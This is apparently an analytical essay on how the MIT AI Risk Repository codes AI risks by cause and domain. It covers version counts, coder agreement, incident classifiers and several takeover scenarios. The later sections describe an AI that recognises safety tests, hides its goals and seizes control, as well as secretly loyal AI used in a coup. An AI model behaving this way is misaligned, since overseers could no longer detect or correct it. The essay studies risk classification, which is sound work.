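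The electricity example is even harder to code. Slattery and colleagues code its timing as "other" because the models consume power during both training and use. "Other" also seems best for entity, because needing electricity isn't a decision or action by the AI, and the sentence doesn't mention the people who chose to build or run it. Coders often decided differently on similar risks, attributing 48% of those in the environmental harm subdomain to AI, 31% to humans and 19% to "other".

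All three codes for intent are defensible in this case. The sentence doesn't specify whose goal is involved, which supports "other". It also describes these models as "known for" their energy needs, so anybody who runs one should expect high energy use, and the definition of "intentional" covers expected outcomes of pursuing a goal. The case for "unintentional" is that people don't build models in order to use up cooling water, and the coders gave that code to 69% of environmental harms. They may have had good reasons in the individual cases, but the figure suggests that they sometimes considered whether anyone *wanted* the harm, when the definition depends only on whether it was expected.

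### Why harms needed a second taxonomy

None of these codes shows what kind of harm is involved. Fake news during an election and a burglary planned with a chatbot would both be coded "human, intentional, post-deployment". The team had hoped for a single classification, but found that some existing frameworks described how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed hazards and harms without exploring their causes. The team couldn't merge the two kinds, because a category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" doesn't correspond to any one item on a list with headings like "misuse" and "noisy training data". They built the Domain Taxonomy for the hazards and harms, and coded each risk in both taxonomies.

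Privacy risks show why it helps to code both cause and subdomain. Samsung employees accidentally gave company secrets to OpenAI when they used ChatGPT to help with programming. An attacker might deliberately probe a model to learn whose records its developers trained it on, and a model might repeat somebody's medical history without anyone trying to extract it. All three belong in the subdomain for compromised privacy, but under the causal rules they would probably be "human, unintentional", "human, intentional" and "AI, unintentional". A company would need different measures against each.

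Slattery and colleagues developed the Domain Taxonomy by the same method, starting from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, which had six areas, from discrimination to environmental harm. One author coded 100 risks with it and found that many technical failures of AI systems fit none of the six areas, so the team added a seventh domain. They also added subdomains for races between developers and for governance failures.

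After coding another 100 risks, the team rewrote the labels that suited only language models and added one for AI welfare and rights. One author then coded the remaining 577 of the 777 risks in the first version of the database. At that point the team separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities, since a system can have such capabilities without pursuing goals of its own. This left 23 subdomains, and a later version added risks from interactions between AI systems.

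The coders treat overlaps differently in the two taxonomies. If a risk fits several domains, they choose the most relevant one rather than "other". For example, a deliberate campaign of AI-generated falsehoods could fit under misinformation or malicious actors, but it gets only one of these codes. Either code is more informative than "other", although someone who searches the database for misinformation may miss the campaign if it was coded under malicious actors.

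In the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues describe the Causal Taxonomy as covering what comes before a risk and the Domain Taxonomy as covering the resulting harms. This is roughly true, but the domain "malicious actors and misuse" is defined by who acts and for what purpose, which are causal factors. It is therefore unsurprising that coders attributed most risks in that domain to intentional human acts.

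The published versions of the Domain Taxonomy also differ. In both papers, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps the two numbers. Anyone who combines data from the papers and the website should match subdomains by name, not number. The wording of subdomain 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, differs in a way that changes its meaning. In the papers, misaligned behaviour may *result in* an AI using dangerous capabilities such as deception, but on the website it may *result from* an AI using them.

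## Reading the counts and checking the coders

People who cite the Repository usually quote its totals. Slattery and colleagues have published three sets of them, in the first preprint (August 2024), the enlarged preprint (April 2025) and the journal article (30 March 2026). The journal article has the current figures.

| | August 2024 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the database | 777 | 1,612 | 1,725 |
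| Source documents | 43 | 65 | 74 |
| Entity: AI | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Entity: human | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Entity: other | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Intent: intentional | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| Intent: unintentional | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Intent: other | 27% | 31% | 30% |
| Timing: pre-deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Timing: post-deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Timing: other | 24% | 25% | 25% |

Some groups don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The 30% for "other" intent in 2026 is the remainder after subtracting the two shares that Slattery and colleagues report. They also give the human share as 38% in their results and 37% in their discussion, so no conclusion should depend on a difference of one percentage point.

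The percentages cover only the entries the team coded by cause, 1,390 in April 2025 and 1,480 in March 2026. The 2026 article gives reasons, with counts, for 223 of the 245 omitted entries. The other 22 may be entries the team found too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

In April 2025, the two largest cells were "human, intentional, post-deployment" (18%) and "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" (15%). None of the other 25 held more than 9%. Fraud and cyberattacks are typical of the human cell, and biased decisions and false answers are typical of the AI cell. The 2026 article leaves the cell percentages to a supplement, but they have probably changed little, since the separate shares for cause, intent and timing hardly moved.

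AI's lead over humans in April 2025 was two percentage points, which is too small to mean much. It amounts to about 28 of the 1,390 risks, so it would have disappeared if the coders had attributed 14 of the AI-caused risks to humans. They also put about 280 risks under "other".

### Why the shares change between versions

The biggest change in the table is the fall in the share attributed to AI, from 51% to 41% in eight months. The share fell because the team added 22 documents that described causes differently, not because AI systems became less dangerous or humans more so.

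A rough calculation shows how different the new documents were. Suppose that the coders had assigned causes to about 700 of the first 777 entries, since they had assigned domains to 706. Then:

- AI-caused risks in August 2024: 0.51 × 700 ≈ 357
- AI-caused risks in April 2025: 0.41 × 1,390 ≈ 570
- AI-caused risks among the 690 newly coded ones: 570 − 357 = 213, or about 31%

The same calculation gives about 44% for humans. So the older documents attributed far more risks to AI than to humans, and the newer ones did the reverse. This assumes that nobody changed the codes of the older entries.

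The new documents also had a disproportionate influence on the totals. The first 43 documents supplied about 18 entries each and the next 22 about 38 each, so a third of the documents produced more than half of the database. Some of them must have divided risks very finely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) put the total at more than 1,000 risks from 56 documents at the end of that year, so the last nine documents before April 2025 supplied perhaps 60 entries each. A few documents with long lists can therefore shift the totals for the whole field.

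Subdomain shares change for the same reason. Environmental harm went from 2% of the risks to 4% between the two preprints, but this doesn't show that the environmental danger from AI doubled.

The near-identical figures for 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that opinion in the field has settled, because the nine documents added in between brought only 113 entries, about 90 of which the team coded by cause. Even if the coders had attributed all of those to AI, its share would have risen only from 41% to about 45%. As a database like this grows, changes in current opinion have less effect on its totals. Comparing the documents by year of publication would be a better way to see how opinion is changing.

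For these reasons, anyone who quotes a share should say which version of the database it comes from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives similar advice in a guide for AI assistants, asking them to expect the databases to change and to check the current page before giving exact counts.

### What the percentages count

Each entry is a category or subcategory of risk in a published taxonomy. The database has at least thirty entries for biased hiring if thirty documents list it, and none for a danger that no document lists. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version, and two of them cover exactly the same 13 subdomains, so their view of the risks from language models counts several times. Counting repeated entries has some value, since a risk that many authors list is one that many take seriously, but repetition by the same authors adds little.

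The counts also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. In April 2025, environmental harm appeared in more documents than toxic content did (38% against 33%), but it accounted for only half as many risk entries (4% against 8%). Toxic content is easy to split into categories such as hate speech, violence and pornography, each of which can become a separate entry. The share of documents that mention a risk is therefore often a better guide than its share of entries to how widely authors recognise it.

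The choice of documents further limits what the totals can show. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English, that dealt with one industry or country, or that covered only one category of risk. Even a thorough, widely used taxonomy of medical AI risks would not qualify. Of the 65 documents, 18 had a corresponding author in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom, and 25 did not describe their methods in any detail. Slattery and colleagues also note that few came from the companies that build the most capable models, apart from Google DeepMind.

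The Repository does not record likelihood or severity, so an entry about a chatbot that swears counts as much as one about the end of human civilisation. Eighteen per cent of the coded descriptions present a risk as a deliberate human act after deployment, but this does not mean that 18 per cent of the danger from AI comes from deliberate misuse, and coding more descriptions would not change that. A company that divided its safety budget in proportion to the count in each cell would spend the most on the risks that taxonomists write about most.

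### One coder for each risk

The percentages also depend on whether different people would have assigned the same codes. Five of the authors copied risks from the documents into the database, and three assigned the codes. They practised together on samples of the documents before extracting the rest individually, and met regularly to settle disagreements. But usually one person extracted each risk and one person coded it, consulting the team where that seemed useful.

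Slattery and colleagues measured agreement when they were deciding which documents to include. Two of them separately screened the same 23 articles by title and abstract and agreed on 21, or 91%. They later checked a tenth of the documents they read in full and agreed on all of them. None of the three versions reports how often two coders agreed on the entity, intent or timing of a risk.

In the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that extracting and coding every risk twice would have reduced the chance of bias or error. They say they have not tested whether other people can use the taxonomies reliably, and recommend a test with coders from outside the team. Outside coders make a better test because people who helped write the definitions and discussed hard cases together will probably agree more than strangers would, even where the written rules are vague.

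Small differences are hard to interpret without figures for agreement between coders, although the lack of those figures doesn't show that the coding is poor. If one coder handled most of the documents added after August 2024 and was more likely than the others to see a human cause, part of the fall in AI's share would reflect who did the coding. Comparisons between two documents have the same problem if different people coded them.

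### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two coders, and it accounts for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders independently classify the same 100 risks as either "human" or "AI".

| | Coder B: human | Coder B: AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: human | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Coder A: AI | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 40 = 75 risks, so the observed agreement is 0.75. But coder A chooses "human" for 50% of the risks and coder B for 45%. If they had assigned their codes at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "human" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the risks and "AI" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.50. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

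kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. A third option, such as "other", adds a third product to the sum for chance agreement, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

The correction matters most when one answer is very common. The 91% agreement on screening came from 23 articles selected at random from a search in which almost everything was irrelevant, so agreement that high could occur by chance. Slattery and colleagues don't break down the screeners' decisions. If each screener had accepted one article, but not the same one, and both had rejected the other 21, they would have agreed on 91% of the articles without agreeing on any to keep. Chance agreement would be about 92%, so kappa would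 be slightly below zero.

If the Repository's kappa were 0.50, its totals might still be fairly reliable. In the example, the coders disagree about 25 risks, but coder A attributes 50% of the risks to humans and coder B 45%, because most of the disagreements cancel out. They would not cancel out if one coder consistently leaned towards a particular answer.

Coders would agree less often on cells than on single questions, because two coders put a risk in the same cell only if they agree on all three questions. If they agreed 75% of the time on each question, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would choose the same cell for only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the risks. The real figure would probably be higher, since a vague description is likely to cause disagreement on all three questions at once. Still, the share of intentional risks is more reliable than the share in a particular cell, and the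 code of any single risk is the least reliable.

A low kappa would show that the definitions need revising, and the pattern of disagreements would show which parts. But the codes could still be wrong if kappa were high, because two people can misread a sentence in the same way, especially if the same person trained them.

An outside group could run this test with fairly little work. The database includes quotations and page numbers, so two people could take a random sample of 100 risks, code them separately by the published rules, and report a kappa for each question. If agreement were near 75%, the margin of error would be about eight points either way.

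### Coding real incidents

A language model assigned the Causal Taxonomy codes that the AI Incident Database gives for 988 real incidents. The model reads the reports of each incident, classifies it by both MIT taxonomies and rates how severe the harm was. Mylius, who built the tool while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) and called it a proof of concept.

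The table compares its results, as they stood in July 2026, with the current shares for the literature.

| | Risks in the literature | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 42% | 699 (71%) |
| Entity: human | 38% | 281 (28%) |
| Entity: other | 21% | 8 (1%) |
| Intent: intentional | 35% | 416 (42%) |
| Intent: unintentional | 35% | 560 (57%) |
| Intent: other | 30% | 12 (1%) |
| Timing: pre-deployment | 13% | 22 (2%) |
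| Timing: post-deployment | 62% | 958 (97%) |
| Timing: other | 25% | 8 (1%) |

MIT's own AI Incident Tracker uses the same raw reports, coded by a language-model pipeline that Arcola AI built and runs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on the Tracker's current overview page that about half of the incidents are intentional and only 2% arose before deployment. An older version of the page, titled *AI Incident Tracker*, had almost the same figures, with 51% intentional.

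The Tracker's figure of half is higher than the AI Incident Database's 42%, even though both apply the same definitions to the same collection. The Tracker may include later incidents, which are more often intentional, or the two sets of codes may come from different models or instructions. The Tracker also sorts incidents by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, and the share it places in the "high risk" level fell from 35% on the older page to 26% on the current one. New incidents or a revised classifier could each explain some of that fall.

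As of May 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had used spot-checks to find and correct mistakes but had not completed a systematic validation, according to its page *How is AI harming us?* The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study that compares the model's codes with the consensus of human experts on ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common.

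Ten incidents can expose a confusing definition, which was one of the pilot's aims, but they are too few to establish an error rate. If the model matched the experts on eight of the ten, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The pilot could also reveal little about how well the model classifies timing. When only 2% of incidents are pre-deployment, ten chosen at random would include none of them about four times in five, and a model that always answered "post-deployment" would then appear very accurate.

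The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. This is the right comparison, because a model shouldn't be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with each other. The result is more reassuring the better the experts agree. If two experts would reach a kappa of only 0.50, a model with the same kappa would still disagree with them often.

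### Incidents compared with the literature

"Other" almost disappears when the model codes incidents. One possible reason is that news reports usually include who did what and when, while a taxonomy entry may be only a few words long. But a language model may also assign a definite category where a careful person would choose "other". Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require a set of incidents coded by both the model and people.

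The gap between AI and humans remains when the "other" codes are excluded. Among risks with a definite entity, the literature attributes about 52% to AI, and among incidents the figure is 71%. One likely reason is that many incidents are malfunctions, which are common but interest theorists less. The subdomain for lack of capability or robustness accounts for 253 incidents, about a quarter of the total, compared with 9% of the risks in the April 2025 database.

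The incident codes also seem inconsistent, because the model labelled 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as human-caused. Even if all 281 of those were intentional, along with all eight under "other", at least 127 incidents must have the codes "AI" and "intentional". AI systems are unlikely to have deliberately caused that many. More likely, the model sometimes recorded AI as the cause because an AI system had made a fake video, but recorded the intent of the swindler who used the video. If so, the 71% figure is too high.

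The evidence on intent has changed since 2021, when Williams and Yampolskiy found malice in about 9% of the 92 incidents they reviewed. In the AI Incident Database, 57% of incidents are now classed as error and 42% as intentional, and on the Tracker's figures error may not lead at all. "Intentional" is a wider category than malice, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 9%, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents from 2021 to 2025, while failures of capability made up a shrinking one. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. This weakens the case for treating accidents as the main source of present harm, though it has little bearing on whether accidents or intentional acts are more likely to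 cause a catastrophe.

Incident counts don't measure frequency either, since they depend on what the public and experts notice and choose to submit. A fake video of a politician can reach millions within hours, but a lending model that rejects slightly too many applicants from one district may run for years before anyone suspects it, and the applicants may never learn that a model was involved. Some of the rise in intentional incidents may therefore come from harms that are easy to see. The low share of incidents before deployment is also unsurprising, since the public rarely hears what goes wrong inside a company.

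Many taxonomies cover systems that don't exist yet, while a database of incidents can contain only what has already happened, so a mismatch between the two doesn't show that the literature is wrong. The mismatch is greatest in the domain of AI safety and failures. Of its 261 incidents, 253 are failures of capability or robustness, so at most eight belong to the other subdomains, which include AI systems that pursue their own goals. In the April 2025 literature, those other subdomains made up about 17% of all risks. The incidents show that such events have rarely reached the public record, but they can't show how likely a misaligned takeover is, because the first one might leave nobody able to report it.

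## Where misaligned takeover lands

The Repository has no category for AI takeover, either in the April 2025 preprint or in the current list on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website. The nearest of its 24 subdomains is 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which contained roughly 100 risks in April 2025. Slattery and colleagues attributed 72% of these risks to AI systems and classified 50% as intentional. They classified the timing of 49% as "other", 31% as "post-deployment" and 19% as "pre-deployment". In the database as a whole, "post-deployment" is the most common timing by a wide margin.

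"AI, intentional" accounts for 49% of the subdomain and "AI, unintentional" for only 7%. Across the whole database, by contrast, unintentional risks from AI systems are about twice as common as intentional ones.

Subdomain 7.1 covers any AI that acts against ethical standards or against the goals of its designers or users, so not every entry is about takeover. A program that exploits a loophole in a game's scoring rules to collect points without playing properly would qualify. The full description also includes the steps of a takeover, in which an AI notices when nobody is monitoring it, misleads people about its goals, and persuades them to give it resources. It then uses those resources to improve and copy itself so that nobody can shut it down. The percentages are therefore a fair guide to how writers present a takeover, although they also cover much milder misbehaviour.

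### The neighbouring subdomains

Coders assign each risk to one subdomain, so some descriptions of takeover are probably in subdomains other than 7.1. The table compares subdomain 7.1 with the most likely alternatives. All figures are percentages of the risks in each subdomain.

| Subdomain | Entity: human / AI / other | Intent: intentional / unintentional / other | Timing: pre / post / other |
|---|---|---|---|
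| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 9 / 72 / 18 | 50 / 13 / 36 | 19 / 31 / 49 |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7 / 91 / 2 | 69 / 15 / 17 | 9 / 44 / 46 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7 / 70 / 24 | 28 / 46 / 26 | 2 / 83 / 15 |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 29 / 26 / 45 | 16 / 39 / 45 | 0 / 74 / 26 |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 68 / 11 / 21 | 42 / 42 / 16 | 21 / 26 / 53 |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 72 / 4 / 23 | 38 / 28 / 34 | 4 / 51 / 45 |

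The dangerous capabilities category has an even higher share of AI-caused, intentional risks than 7.1. Having a capability isn't an outcome of pursuing a goal, and a model that can write malware may never write any, so the coders probably recorded the uses of these capabilities described in the source documents, such as an AI deceiving the people who oversee it.

Multi-agent risks also come mainly from AI systems, but more of them are unintentional than intentional. Slattery and colleagues cite an example from a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, in which some driving models had learned American customs for making way for an emergency vehicle and others had learned Indian ones. The models blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing a path. AI systems that secretly cooperate against people would belong in the same subdomain but would be coded as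 intentional. Only three documents in the database discuss multi-agent risks, so the percentages for this subdomain may reflect how one or two groups of researchers write.

People are the usual cause in the last two subdomains of the table. Loss of human agency has no usual cause, and its most common entity code is "other". The percentages for competitive dynamics are consistent with a total of only 19 entries, so coding one entry differently would change them by about five points, and a few new entries on competition between developers could change that row noticeably.

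### How the AI's betrayal became intentional

Slattery and colleagues at first mapped the treacherous turn as unintentional, but their final definitions allow it to be coded as intentional. In 7.1, they coded AI-caused risks as intentional seven times as often as unintentional.

Whether a misaligned takeover counts as intentional depends on whose goal is considered. The developers wanted a system that works for them, so a betrayal is an accident from their point of view, but the AI planned it. The final definition refers to the pursuit of a goal, and the preprint's description of its methods specifies that the goal belongs to "an entity". If the AI is the entity that causes the risk, the relevant goal is the AI's own. The short definition that coders use omits "an entity", so someone who has only the table of codes might still ask what the developers expected. Neither wording requires the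 AI to be conscious or to mean harm in a human sense.

The change affects the treacherous turn (h) but not self-improvement before release (g). Pathway g can still be classified as unintentional, because an AI that acquires a harmful goal while rewriting itself didn't expect to acquire it.

Anyone converting older classifications into the Repository's codes should therefore avoid the preprint's table of pathways, which records the first mapping. That mapping would put a treacherous turn under "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", which holds 15% of the database and where most other entries are ordinary errors. The final definitions put it under "AI, intentional, post-deployment", which holds 5%. The two cells call for different precautions. More testing helps with a system that makes mistakes, but an AI that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass any number of them, and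 each pass would make its developers more confident.

### Five scenarios

People use "takeover" for several different events. The table gives codes for five of them in both matrices. The codes come from applying the Repository's rules to the wording in the first column, not from the database itself, so different wording could change them.

| Scenario | Repository codes | Yampolskiy's cells | Nearest subdomain |
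|---|---|---|---|
| A released AI that has hidden its goals seizes control | AI, intentional, post-deployment | parts in c, d, g and h | 7.1 |
| An unreleased AI seizes control from inside the company that made it | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | g or h | 7.1 |
| A leader seizes power with AI systems that are secretly loyal to him | Human, intentional, post-deployment | a and b | 6.1 |
| A group builds an AI to destroy humanity | Human, intentional, pre-deployment | a | 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) |
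| Competition moves decisions from people to AI until people can't take them back | Other, other, post-deployment | none | 5.2 |

Only the first two are misaligned takeovers. In the third and fourth, the AI does what somebody built it to do, and in the fifth, no AI needs to seize anything.

The much simpler scheme in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) would group the scenarios in the same way. It divides risks into misalignment, misuse, and systemic risks that no single actor intended. The two takeovers by an AI would count as misalignment, the leader and the destructive group as misuse, and the slow loss of control as systemic. The Repository adds timing, the only code that separates the two misaligned takeovers from each other, or the leader from the group. Timing is also the least definite code for the entries in 7.1.

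### The treacherous turn in detail

Suppose a company trains an AI to run delivery networks and rewards it for finishing jobs quickly. The more vehicles and computers it controls, the faster it finishes, so training leaves it with the goal of controlling as much as it can. It recognises the company's safety tests and takes control of only what it needs during them. The company releases it, and customers are delighted for two years. By then it runs ports, warehouses and the software that schedules power stations. One night it locks the human operators out of all of them, and nobody can get back in.

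The case is "human, unintentional, pre-deployment" when classified by its root cause. The cause is human because people chose the reward, much as people choose poor training data in the codebook's example of a human cause. It is unintentional because they expected fast deliveries, not a grab for power, and pre-deployment because they chose the reward before any customer used the system.

Classified by its proximate cause, the takeover is "AI, intentional, post-deployment". The AI locked the operators out, it did so because control was its goal, and customers had been using it for two years. Two coders could agree on every fact and still disagree on cause, intent and timing if one classifies the proximate cause and the other an earlier one.

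A coder who treats the story as a whole has to choose "other" three times, because two answers apply to each question. This follows the rules most faithfully but is the least useful result, because the end of human control over the economy would go in the same cell as entries too vague to classify. Coding each link in the chain separately would keep the information, but one risk would then have several codes.

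In 7.1, the wording of the source documents usually seems to lead coders to record the proximate cause, the AI's act, rather than the root cause, the developers' mistake. They coded 49% of the entries as "AI, intentional", which matches the proximate cause, and only 4% as "human, unintentional", which matches the root cause. Another 16% are "other" for both entity and intent. Yet the subdomain's definition allows that humans may introduce the misaligned behaviour during design and development. As with biased systems, the codes usually leave out developers because of how the descriptions are worded, so the 72% figure does not show that developers have little to do with misaligned AI.

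The codes for timing are less one-sided. Since 49% of the entries are "AI, intentional" and only 31% are post-deployment, at least 18% combine an AI's intentional act with some other timing. Slattery and colleagues suggest that risks of this kind may occur at several points during development and deployment. This follows from their description of the subdomain, in which a misaligned AI may appear aligned while hiding objectives that it plans to pursue "once deployed or sufficiently empowered". If it waits for deployment, it plans before release and acts afterwards. It could also become powerful enough to act well before its release, or years after it.

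Some newer schemes that use the same three questions would force a choice. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, allows two answers to each question and assigns every incident exactly one of the eight resulting causal types. Its coders could not answer "other" for the delivery AI and would have to name either the developers' mistake or the AI's act, although they could tag the incident with several subdomains. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, names the AI system as the responsible entity whenever a failure is intrinsic to its design. Under that rule, even the root cause would be attributed to the AI, and the code would omit the company that chose the reward.

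In Yampolskiy's matrix the parts of the story fall in different cells:

- **c (by mistake, before release):** The harmful goal came from a design error. Yampolskiy includes "drives for independence or dominance" among the unwanted behaviours that such errors produce.
- **d (by mistake, after release):** Nobody noticed the goal once customers had the system. In this cell he also mentions an AI that kills people to protect itself from them.
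- **g (independently, before release):** This cell would apply if the AI had acquired the goal by rewriting itself during development.
- **h (independently, after release):** The AI pretended to be harmless for years and then took over.

Strictly, the delivery AI belongs in cell c, the cell for design errors before release. The rows record when a system acquired its dangerous property, and the delivery AI acquired its goal in training, then kept it and waited. Yampolskiy put the treacherous turn in cell h, but that cell's column is for systems that change themselves, which the delivery AI never did. Any treacherous turn whose goal comes from training also belongs in c. This classification has the practical advantage of directing attention to the stage at which the developers could still have found the goal and removed it.

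### The other four scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a forecast written as a story, made the takeover from inside a developer well known. In the story, the danger comes from AI that a company uses for its own research. If the delivery company had kept its AI for internal use, and the AI had taken over the company's computers and then everything connected to them, the codes for entity and intent would stay the same, because the AI would still act and still expect the result. The timing would change to "pre-deployment", because in the Repository, deployment begins when end users have the system. If employees who use the AI every day count as end users, the timing would remain "post-deployment".

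Changing this one code moves the scenario to a cell with less than 2% of the database. That share may understate concern about takeovers from inside a developer, because descriptions that don't say when the takeover happens go under "other", and some of them probably cover this case. In Yampolskiy's matrix, the scenario belongs in g if the rows are divided by release date. If they are divided by ability, which he prefers for self-improving systems, it belongs in h as soon as the AI is superhuman.

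*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) covers secretly loyal AI. Suppose the head of an AI company has two engineers train its models to obey him above everybody else. Some years later the army depends on those models, and he orders them to arrest the government. The root cause, the secret training, is human, intentional and pre-deployment. The proximate cause, his order, differs only in being post-deployment, so the Repository's categories fit this case much better than they fit a treacherous turn. In Yampolskiy's matrix, the training is sabotage by an insider (a) and the order is deliberate misuse (b).

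It is hard to tell which scenario has occurred. To the company's other engineers, the secret loyalty is an unwanted goal. If the models disobeyed the government and nobody had yet found the leader's order, investigators might reasonably suspect a misaligned AI and record "AI, intentional". Finding the order would change their minds, but even exhaustive study of the models' behaviour on the day might not reveal it.

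Power centralization is the closest subdomain to such a coup. Slattery and colleagues warn that a regime that has built AI into its methods of social control may be extremely difficult to remove. But only 38% of its entries are "human, intentional". Many of the others concern the cost of building advanced AI, which could leave a few companies dominant without any plot.

The AI built to destroy is the easiest of the five to code. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher John Searle, who found it easy to imagine robots programmed to kill every human they recognise. People make that decision before the system is in use, and they expect the result. A coder might choose "post-deployment" if the description focused on the attack, or "AI" if it focused on the robots, but the intent would be coded the same way in every version.

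A harder case to classify is one in which a government builds autonomous weapons for use against a single enemy and loses control of them. Slattery and colleagues accept that such weapons could cause harm that neither their developers nor their operators intended, though in most cases they attribute the risk to a deliberate human decision. If the weapons then kept people from switching them off, the scenario would become a misaligned takeover that began as a deliberate military project, and Yampolskiy's first and second columns would both apply.

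The cell "human, intentional, pre-deployment" contains only 2% of the database. This is striking because the classification grew out of Yampolskiy's matrix, and he thought malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety. Slattery and colleagues said the gap may be important to address, given growing concern about people who might create dangerous AI. The gap partly reflects how people write about misuse. The much larger cell for intentional human acts after deployment (18%) includes crimes committed with existing systems, and most criminals have no reason to build their own.

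*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the slowest route. A bank lets an AI approve loans because its rivals do, a ministry lets one draft regulations because staff are expensive, and a newspaper lets one choose the front page. Each decision is sensible, but after twenty years people no longer understand the institutions that govern them well enough to regain control of them. This could happen even if every AI worked exactly as its makers wanted.

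"Other" is the best code for entity, because managers, officials and AI systems all contribute and competition is none of these. It is also the best code for intent, because each handover of control is deliberate but the overall result is not. These codes match the largest group of entries (32%) under loss of human agency, which is "other" on both questions. That subdomain includes the case in which organisations hand control to AI to stay competitive. If a writer emphasises the race more than the loss of control, the risk may go under competitive dynamics, where 68% of entries are "human" and intentional and unintentional risks each make up 42%. Coders could therefore give the same process quite different codes.

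Another problem is that, under this definition of "intentional", publishing a good forecast could change a risk from unintentional to intentional. If economists warned the bank and the ministry every year that people were losing control, and both carried on, the loss would become an expected outcome of pursuing their goals, and so count as intentional.

Yampolskiy's matrix has no cell for this scenario. His nearest example, in cell d, is an AI tasked with protecting humanity that becomes an overly "strict parent" and stops people from exercising free will. But that is a fault in one system, and no system in the story about the bank and the ministry is faulty. He does mention AI that competes with people for jobs, which he calls a mild type of danger. Other classifications fit the slow case better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews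 several, including one that separates decisive existential risks from accumulative ones and another, based on accountability, that lists "diffusion of responsibility" as a separate type.

### What shares a cell with a takeover

The causal codes don't record severity, so a takeover falls in the same cell as much smaller harms. In April 2025 the coders classified 6% of the risks from toxic content, or about seven entries, as both AI-caused and intentional. 88% of toxic-content risks are post-deployment, so most of the seven probably have the same three codes as the treacherous turn.

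Takeover is still overrepresented among the intentional acts of AI systems. Subdomain 7.1 accounts for more than a third of all "AI, intentional" entries in the database, and dangerous capabilities account for more than a quarter, on a rough estimate from the subdomain shares. Filtering by this code therefore narrows a search for takeover risks, but it doesn't separate catastrophic outcomes from minor misbehavior.

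The mixture is worse in the cell that contains the leader's coup, which also includes students submitting essays written by a chatbot. Slattery and colleagues list plagiarism under fraud, a subdomain where 75% of the entries are classified as human and intentional and 93% as post-deployment.

A separate scale for severity would help. *RiskNet* gives each incident one of the four risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, which should at least separate minor incidents, such as a chatbot being rude, from a coup. But those levels come from a law that regulates uses of AI, and there is none above "unacceptable", so a banned system for scoring citizens and the violent overthrow of a government could both get the top rating.

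Anyone looking for takeover risks in the Repository should therefore start from the subdomains, not a causal cell. In April 2025, 7.1 and 7.2 together had about 150 entries, few enough to read in a day. Filtering 7.1 for "AI, intentional, post-deployment" would discard more than two-thirds of its entries, including all those that present the developers' mistake as the main cause. Finding coups and gradual disempowerment requires a separate search through the subdomains on power centralization, competitive dynamics and loss of human agency, where the word "takeover" may never appear.

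## Who caused it, and who intended it

Coders can disagree about the cause of an ordinary accident as easily as about the cause of a takeover. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared the car would look bad next to competitors' cars if it braked too readily. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

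### Choosing one link in the chain

The car would probably have stopped if the engineers had left the brake enabled, and they might have done so if they had worried less about competitors or their jobs. A coder could record "AI" because the car failed to stop, "human" because the engineers disabled the brake, or "other" because the pressure came from a market. Removing any one of these causes might have saved the victim, but the coder must choose one as the main cause to answer the Repository's entity question.

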